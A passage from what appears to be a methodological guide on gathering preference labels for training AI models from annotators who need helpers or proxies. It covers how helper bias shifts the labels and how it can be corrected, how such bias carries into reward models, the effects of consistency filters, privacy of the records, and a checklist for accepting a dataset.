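| How far all the helpers pull together | The same annotators choosing without a helper |
| An annotator's own taste for short answers | Several choices by that annotator, with at least two helpers |
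| A helper's pull towards the first answer | Random order of the answers |
| A helper who sways only certain people | Many choices by each pair of annotator and helper |

Chew and colleagues offer a practical way to fit models of this kind. Their measurement-error framework uses mixed-effects logistic regression to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in labels. They tried it on 500 items for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from another and had later reviewed the labels. The standard deviation was 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for labelling rounds, on the same log-odds scale as the Bradley-Terry gap.

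If helpers also differed by 0.30, a typical helper would move a question from 50% to about 57%, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.02. But four annotators are too few for a reliable estimate, and the study measured errors against a consensus label, whereas disagreeing with the majority about a preference is not an error. The data also included no helpers, so the study supports the method more than any particular number.

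### Why more data doesn't remove a shared bias

Suppose annotators compare two answers to "How do I change my bank PIN?" Answer A tells the person to ask a carer, while answer B gives the steps. Only 40% truly prefer A, but helpers replace 20% of all answers with A, regardless of what the annotator wanted. The dataset will show:

share recorded for A = 20% + (80% × 40%) = 52%

The wrong answer wins, and a bigger dataset only makes the result look more certain. These margins of error leave out any differences between helpers:

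| Choices collected | Share for A | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52% | 6.9 points |
| 2,000 | 52% | 2.2 points |
| 20,000 | 52% | 0.7 points |

A careful analyst with 200 choices would call the question undecided, but with 20,000 would confidently report that most people want the chatbot to send them to a carer.

Agreement between helpers doesn't reveal the error either. If every helper replaces the same 20%, each helper's group will show about 52%, and the estimated ρ will be close to zero.

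#### Correcting for a known replacement rate

If the project knows how many answers helpers replaced, it can reverse the calculation:

true share for A = (recorded share − replacement rate) / (1 − replacement rate)

In this example, that is (52% − 20%) / 80%, or 40%. The correction makes the result less precise, because only 80% of the answers contain information about annotators. With 200 choices, the margin of error rises from 6.9 to about 8.7 percentage points.

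The project will rarely know the rate exactly. Suppose reviewers watch a random sample of 300 recorded comparisons and find that the helper replaced the annotator's answer with A in 60 of them. The estimated rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the true share for A could be anywhere from 36% to 43%, before allowing for sampling error in the 52%. That is precise enough to conclude that most people prefer B, because B has the majority as long as helpers replaced more than 4% of the answers with A.

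The formula works only if helpers always substitute A and do so equally often whatever the annotator wants. If they substitute A half the time and B half the time, the recorded share is 42%, and subtracting the full 20% would give 27.5% instead of the correct 40%. Reviewers should therefore note which answer the helper substituted. They can count only the replacements they can see, so they may miss subtler influence, such as a raised eyebrow.

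A direct comparison doesn't require knowing the rate. For annotators who can sometimes answer alone, the project randomly assigns each comparison to be answered privately or with a helper. If A gets 40% of 500 private choices and 52% of 500 helped ones, the difference is 12 points, with a margin of error of at least six. The result may not apply to people who always need help, since they could be easier to sway. The change in format may also affect choices, for instance if a recorded voice makes long instructions harder to follow.

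These methods correct the total, but they can't identify which individual answers came from helpers.

### How the shift reaches a trained model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out the path from biased labels to a biased model for stressed annotators, and the same mathematics covers helpers. Let f be the fraction of choices made under the distorting influence, and let δ be how much that influence changes the probability of choosing A:

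recorded share = true share + f × δ

In the PIN example, f is 0.2. Helpers raise the chance of A from 40% to 100% in those cases, so δ is 0.6. The product is 12 percentage points, which matches the shift from 40% to 52%. The formula leaves out the intra-interviewer correlation because it affects how precisely a project can measure the shift, not its size.

The reward model then turns the shares into scores. If it fits them exactly, the score gap between A and B moves from −0.41 to 0.08, a change of 0.49. If helpers consistently favour answers that mention a carer, the model may also give higher scores to any answer that does so, even on new questions.

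Finally, training the language model on those scores can enlarge the shift. The amount depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Under ideal training, the odds of producing A instead of B are multiplied by exp(change in score gap / λ). The table below assumes that A and B are the only possible answers and that the starting model produces them equally often:

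| λ | How often the model gives A, trained on true preferences | How often it gives A, trained on recorded preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 69% |

With a weak penalty, a 12-point error in the data becomes a 67-point difference in what the model does. Real models choose among a vast number of answers and never reach the ideal solution, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect.

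Helpers usually shift a large dataset very little on general questions, because answers from helped annotators make up a tiny part of it. If the project's annotators supplied 1% of all the choices about PINs, the overall share for A would move by only about a tenth of a point. But they might supply half of the choices about living in a care home, where the same behaviour by helpers would move the share by six points. Helpers are also more likely to have strong opinions about care homes than about PINs.

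The rater-state framework is still a hypothesis that nobody has tested on a deployed system, and evidence that stress shifts labels would not show that helpers shift them.

A project could test for helpers' influence on a small scale by collecting private and helped choices from the same annotators on the same pairs, some weeks apart, with half the annotators starting in each condition. It would then fit one reward model to each set of choices and use both to score new answers. If the model fitted to helped choices consistently gave higher scores than the other model to answers that mention a carer, the helpers' influence would have spread beyond the pairs they saw. To rule out chance, the project should also split the private choices randomly in half, fit a model to each half and measure how much those two models disagree.

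## Deciding which answers to train on and what to report

Even a careful team will collect some answers it can't fully trust. A supporter may have hinted at one option, an annotator may have chosen A on Monday and B on Thursday, or a proxy may have guessed. The team can handle these answers in five ways, each of which risks a different error.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
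| Keep at full weight | The doubt is slight, such as a supporter explaining one word | Training on a helper's preference as if it were the annotator's |
| Down-weight | The project has measured how often this kind of answer is wrong | Giving people who need support less say, while any bias remains in a weaker form |
| Model separately | There are plenty of answers of each kind | Mistaking a bias that helpers share for the taste of the people they help |
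| Collect again | The annotator is willing and the project can fix the problem | Tiring the annotator, or asking until the answer suits the project |
| Exclude | There is good evidence that someone else chose | Producing a dataset that looks clean because it leaves out people who need support |

A project can exclude some of a person's answers and still keep the person as an annotator. George chose the first option in nine of ten reversed pairs, so his choices show almost nothing about his preferences between long texts, but he may have clear preferences between voices or pictures. The project can drop his choices between texts and ask him about those instead.

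The project should write its rules before anyone knows which output is winning. Otherwise, staff who hope the newer model wins may in good faith find more reasons to doubt the votes against it. The project should also report its results under a different rule. For example, *Trends in Memory Function and Memory Impairment Among Older Adults* used an American survey in which the share of proxy interviews fell from about 10% to 4.5% over two decades, which could have made memory appear to worsen. The researchers ran a comparable analysis with and without proxy respondents and found no such effect.

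### Dropping inconsistent annotators

A common way to clean data is to remove people whose answers don't fit together. Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect on a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, for which 100 online workers rated the harmfulness of 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They then calculated a ratio for each person and theme with at least five ratings:

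inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. A much lower ratio suggests the person has a steady view of the theme.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers also simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority vote for 18.6% of prompts.

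The effect looks smaller in the appendix, where 17 of the 150 classifications (11.3%) flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The two counts together make 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them. Even at 11.3%, a routine-looking filter changed the result for about one prompt in nine.

The new classifications weren't necessarily better. Li and colleagues included prompts at different levels of harm, so two prompts on the same theme may deserve very different ratings. Someone who reads each one closely could therefore look less consistent than someone who rates everything about self-harm as severe. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

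Repeating an identical item gives clearer evidence. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases of someone scoring the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of these cases as reflecting no real preference. But if a greeting gives people nothing to judge, the project should remove the greeting from the data rather than exclude the annotator.

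#### What inconsistency can mean

Vulnerable annotators may answer inconsistently because of fatigue, memory problems or a badly designed task. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Atypical survey response patterns as early indicators of dementia onset*, analysed questionnaires from 76,350 people aged 50 or over in eight long-running studies. People whose answers were one standard deviation more erratic had about a 25% higher risk of later dementia, after adjustment for age, sex, education and deaths. This link is too weak to diagnose anyone, but a strict consistency filter would tend to remove people whose memory was starting to fail.

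Filters that require complete answers have the same problem. *Effects of age and cognitive function on data quality of standardized surveys* found that nursing-home residents with moderate cognitive impairment were 3.8 times as likely as other residents to leave at least 5% of a pain survey blank.

The pattern of inconsistent answers often suggests a remedy. If an annotator's choices on repeated items match early in a session but not late, the project should shorten the sessions. If they match for short texts but not long ones, it should use short texts. If they match with one supporter but not another, someone should watch the recordings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items to score one person's consistency reliably, which would at least double the work for someone making 15 comparisons. Most projects will learn more by pooling repeats across annotators to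 compare formats, supporters and times of day than by ranking annotators.

#### When the consistent answer is the helper's

Suppose Nadia chooses alone and gives the same answer both times in seven of ten repeated pairs, because some are close calls. Omar's helper always steers him to the more cautious answer, so his choices match in all ten. A rule that requires eight matches would discard Nadia's answers and keep Omar's, even though his reflect his helper's steering.

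Something similar happens with spam, meaning careless or dishonest answers from paid workers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common reliability scores on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the few recognisable spammers tended to repeat the same answer instead of answering randomly. The scores often flagged genuine annotators who disagreed with the majority. With every method, removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine annotators.

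In the hypothetical project, 5% of the 200 annotators would be ten people. The figure comes from only two datasets of online workers, so it isn't safe to use as a quota for vulnerable annotators. But a project that plans to remove 40 people for unusual answers should expect to lose many real opinions.

### A result that depends on the proxies

Suppose the project asks about two answers to "Can I go to the shops on my own?" Answer A says to ask a carer first, and answer B gives a checklist for going alone.

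| Who answered | Chose A | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided annotators | 41 of 90 | 45.6% |
| Supported annotators | 35 of 70 | 50% |
| Proxies | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| Everyone | 104 of 200 | 52% |
| Everyone except proxies | 76 of 160 | 47.5% |

A wins if the project counts the proxies' answers and loses otherwise. However, the margins of error on the two totals are about seven and eight points, before allowing for differences between helpers, so neither total establishes a majority.

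Down-weighting the proxies doesn't settle the matter either. If each proxy counts as half a vote, A gets 90 of 180 votes, an exact tie. A wins at any higher weight and B wins at any lower one, so the project would be choosing the result by choosing the weight.

The proxies do differ from the annotators who answered for themselves. The gap is 22.5 points, with a margin of error of about 16, so it probably isn't chance. But it has at least two plausible explanations:

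- The proxies may be biased. If the 40 people they represent have the same tastes as everyone else, about 19 would choose A, and the proxies have added nine votes for asking a carer. The correct total is then about 47.5%.
- The people may be different. Those who need a proxy may also need more help at the shops, and 28 of them may really prefer A. The correct total is then 52%, and leaving out the proxies causes the error.

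Both explanations fit the table, and so would a mixture of the two. Comparing similar people would partly solve this problem. *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*, a study of Americans on Medicare, found that people over 85 and people with dementia were more likely to have proxies and also had more health problems. The researchers therefore matched people on personal characteristics and chronic conditions before comparing the two kinds of report. The hypothetical project could match people on age and support needs, but it can't match them on how much they value going out alone unless it can ask them.

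#### What paired answers would add

Paired answers separate the two explanations because the annotator and the proxy answer for the same person. Suppose 60 of the supported annotators choose between A and B themselves, while someone who could act as their proxy predicts each choice without seeing it:

| | Proxy predicted A | Proxy predicted B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator chose A | 24 | 6 |
| Annotator chose B | 18 | 12 |

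The annotators chose A 50% of the time, but the proxies predicted A 70% of the time. Differences between people can't explain this gap, since both figures describe the same 60 people. The proxies made 24 mistakes, and 18 of these were wrong predictions of A. If their mistakes were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. If both figures had been 70%, the proxies would have shown no overall bias, though they could still have been wrong about individuals.

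These results would make bias the more likely explanation for the original gap, but they wouldn't show what the other 40 people want. Proxies for people who can't answer may make different mistakes. The proxies in these results also predicted A for 80% of the annotators who chose A and 60% of those who chose B, so their predictions are weak evidence of anyone's choice. Correcting the original 28 votes for A with those rates suggests that half of the 40 people prefer A. One more proxy vote for A would raise the estimate to 62.5%, so the correction is too unstable to use.

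The project should train on the 160 answers that annotators gave themselves and keep the 40 proxy answers in a separate file of predictions. It should report all five rows of the first table, describe the result as undecided, and state that the training data contain no direct evidence from the 40 people with proxies. If the model will advise people like them, the project should try easier formats with them before release and separately ask carers or clinicians which answer is safe.

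Including the proxies for one question hardly affects training, because it moves the Bradley-Terry score gap only from −0.10 to 0.08. Including them matters much more if they favour asking a carer in hundreds of comparisons, because the reward model can learn that preference as a general rule.

#### Modelling groups separately

With many comparisons, a project could estimate a separate preference for each group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a method that estimates each group's answer to each item and how often each annotator departs from it, and tests it on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group that sometimes held different opinions. The method's estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one right answer for everyone. It was less accurate for the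 minority, because each item had only five labels and some had too few from minority annotators.

The method would help if supported annotators really had different tastes, because it wouldn't treat their disagreement with the majority as error. But it assumes that a group's shared answer is genuine, so it can't distinguish the annotators' opinions from their supporters'. If every supporter nudged people towards A, the model would predict that supported annotators prefer A.

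### Clean data with people missing

Staff may exclude disabled people without intending to, or without knowing they have. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI at a large technology company. One data scientist had found unintelligible recordings in a speech dataset, and a colleague said they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this, and nobody had a plan for the recordings, so the data scientist left them out of the analysis.

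The remaining recordings were easier to analyse, and any accuracy figure based on them would probably look better. Another data scientist pointed out that people who can't use a voice product also can't use it to report the problem. Rules meant to protect people can also exclude them. One researcher wanted to study employees who used assistive technology, but approval took so long that the team moved on to other work. These accounts come from one company, so they show how exclusion happens but not how often.

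Leaving out people with proxies can also remove very different shares of the groups being compared. *Cognitive health among older adults in the United States and in England* excluded people with proxies because they hadn't taken the cognitive tests. This removed 12% of the American sample but only 2% of the English one.

Suppose a consistency rule removes nine of the hypothetical project's 90 unaided annotators and 28 of its 70 supported ones. The remaining annotators are more consistent, but the supported share of the annotators who answered for themselves falls from 44% to 34%. The project could restore the balance by counting each of the 42 remaining supported annotators as 1.5 people, but that works only if those 42 have the same preferences as the 28 the rule removed, who probably found the task harder. The project should therefore publish how many people it invited, how many started,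 and how many it excluded and why, separately for each type of help.

#### Letting disabled annotators write the rules

People who share annotators' experience may recognise useful information that others would discard. Tang and colleagues worked with people who stutter to develop guidelines for labelling stuttered speech. They began with two AI professionals who stutter, tested the draft with two speech therapists (one of whom stutters), and then asked four people to review the labels on recordings of their own speech.

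One of the AI professionals thought an earlier dataset followed a "rigid playbook", in which every drawn-out "um" counted as stuttering even if the speaker was only thinking. He listened for breathing and strain in the voice instead. The dataset's three-second clips made this harder by cutting off the surrounding conversation. The new guidelines warn developers against cutting out stretches without speech, because they may contain part of the stutter.

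The guidelines didn't remove all disagreement. For example, the two therapists sometimes counted different numbers of repeated sounds. The study was also small and didn't test whether the new labels improved speech recognition. Still, it gives good reason to think some of the apparent noise in the labels came from the instructions and the clip length.

Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, describes a similar process for labelling anti-autistic language. Annotators simplified the labelling scheme in a design session. Rizvi took annotators' disagreement with their own earlier labels as evidence that the task was difficult.

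A preference project could pay a small group of annotators with different support needs to review its rules before collection starts. They could watch staged examples and decide what should count as a choice, a refusal or "I don't know". For instance, they might object to a rule that discards any answer given after 30 seconds of silence. Later, with permission from the people recorded, they could review a sample of the answers the project plans to exclude. The project should publish what they objected to and what it changed, because a project can easily ask for advice and then ignore it.

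### What each record needs

A developer can only apply these rules if the dataset contains more than the winning answer. Each comparison should include these fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who answered | Annotator, proxy, software prediction or unknown |
| Type of help | Read both answers aloud; explained "reimbursement" |
| Helper code | H07, or "none"; one other person present |
| Raw response | Pointed to the left card after 12 seconds |
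| Stored choice | B |
| Authorship check | Not needed, passed, failed or not done, with the date and type of answer tested |
| Language or format changes | Translated from English; shortened from 300 words to 60 |
| Presentation | B on the left and heard first; exact text shown |
| Decision | Kept at full weight, with the rule that applied |

Large surveys already collect some of this information. The National Cancer Institute's *Case-Mix Adjustment Guidance* lists "received help responding" and "proxy answered questions" as separate variables for adjusting American Medicare survey results. In *Design and measurement in a study of war exposure, health, and aging*, interviewers in Vietnam recorded after every section how much other people had helped. Recording this for each comparison is better, because a helper's role can change during a session.

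Surveys also limit which questions a proxy can answer. The Vietnamese study asked proxies only factual questions, leaving out matters such as marital satisfaction. National Core Indicators' *How We Gather Data* describes an American disability survey in which only the person receiving services may answer one section, but a proxy may assist with another. A preference project could likewise reserve comparisons about tone or humour for annotators themselves. Under RAND's instructions for a patient survey, employees of the organisation that provides or pays for the care may not help or act as proxies.

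#### Keeping the records private

The details that make an answer easy to check can also identify the annotator. A care worker who sees "H07, Tuesday morning, points with left hand" may know who preferred the answer about making a complaint. Replacing names with codes doesn't solve this, because people in the home know who works with whom.

The project should split the data into three files. The training file contains the prompt, the exact answers shown, the choice, any weight and a broad label such as "supported". A restricted file for people checking the data holds the helper codes, raw responses, dates and test results. A third file links codes to names, and the project stores it separately and deletes it on a fixed date. Videos need their own consent and deletion date. In published tables, the project can combine groups of fewer than ten people, although a larger group may still be recognisable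 if everyone in it lives in the same home.

Managers and helpers should not see individual answers. The Partnership for People with Disabilities' *Frequently Asked Questions* promises this for a Virginia survey, and the state agency responsible for services receives only the combined results.

The project usually doesn't need to store a diagnosis, because a note such as "needs text read aloud" is more useful and less revealing. It should treat consistency scores as health information, since they can be a sign of cognitive decline. It should also tell annotators in plain language how long they have to withdraw, and what deleting an answer will and won't undo once a model has trained on it.

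### An acceptance checklist

Someone who didn't collect the data, such as a developer thinking of buying it, can use this checklist with the project's report and supervised access to a random sample of 50 records. If 5% of the records contain a mistake, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one. A "no" to any of the first six questions is a reason to reject the data as evidence of annotators' own preferences, at least until the project fixes the problem. A "no" to a later question limits what the data can support.

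1. Does every record state who answered and what help they had, with "unknown" where the project can't tell?
2. Do the stored choices match the raw responses when a reviewer codes those responses without seeing the stored choices?
3. Wherever an annotator could respond only through a facilitator or one person's interpretation, did that pair pass an authorship test for this kind of answer? If not, does the dataset mark the author as unknown and leave the answer out of the annotators' totals?
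4. Did the project obtain valid consent for this use, without relying on an untested facilitator, and did it stop when people resisted?
5. Does the report show how many people the project invited, started with and excluded, separately for each type of help?
6. Does the training file leave out helper codes, exact times and other details that would let staff recognise someone?
7. Did the project set its rules for excluding and weighting answers before it knew which output was winning?
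8. Does the same output win with and without the proxies and other doubtful answers? If not, treat the result as undecided.
9. If the data include proxy answers, did the project compare some proxies' predictions with annotators' own choices, and report the direction of the mistakes?
10. Did annotators judge some pairs twice, in both orders, and does the report give the results for each format and type of help?
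11. Do the margins of error allow for differences between helpers, and did the project compare some helped choices with private ones?
12. Does the text in each record match what the annotator saw or heard, including any translation or shortening?
13. Did people with support needs like the annotators' review the rules, and does the report say what changed as a result?
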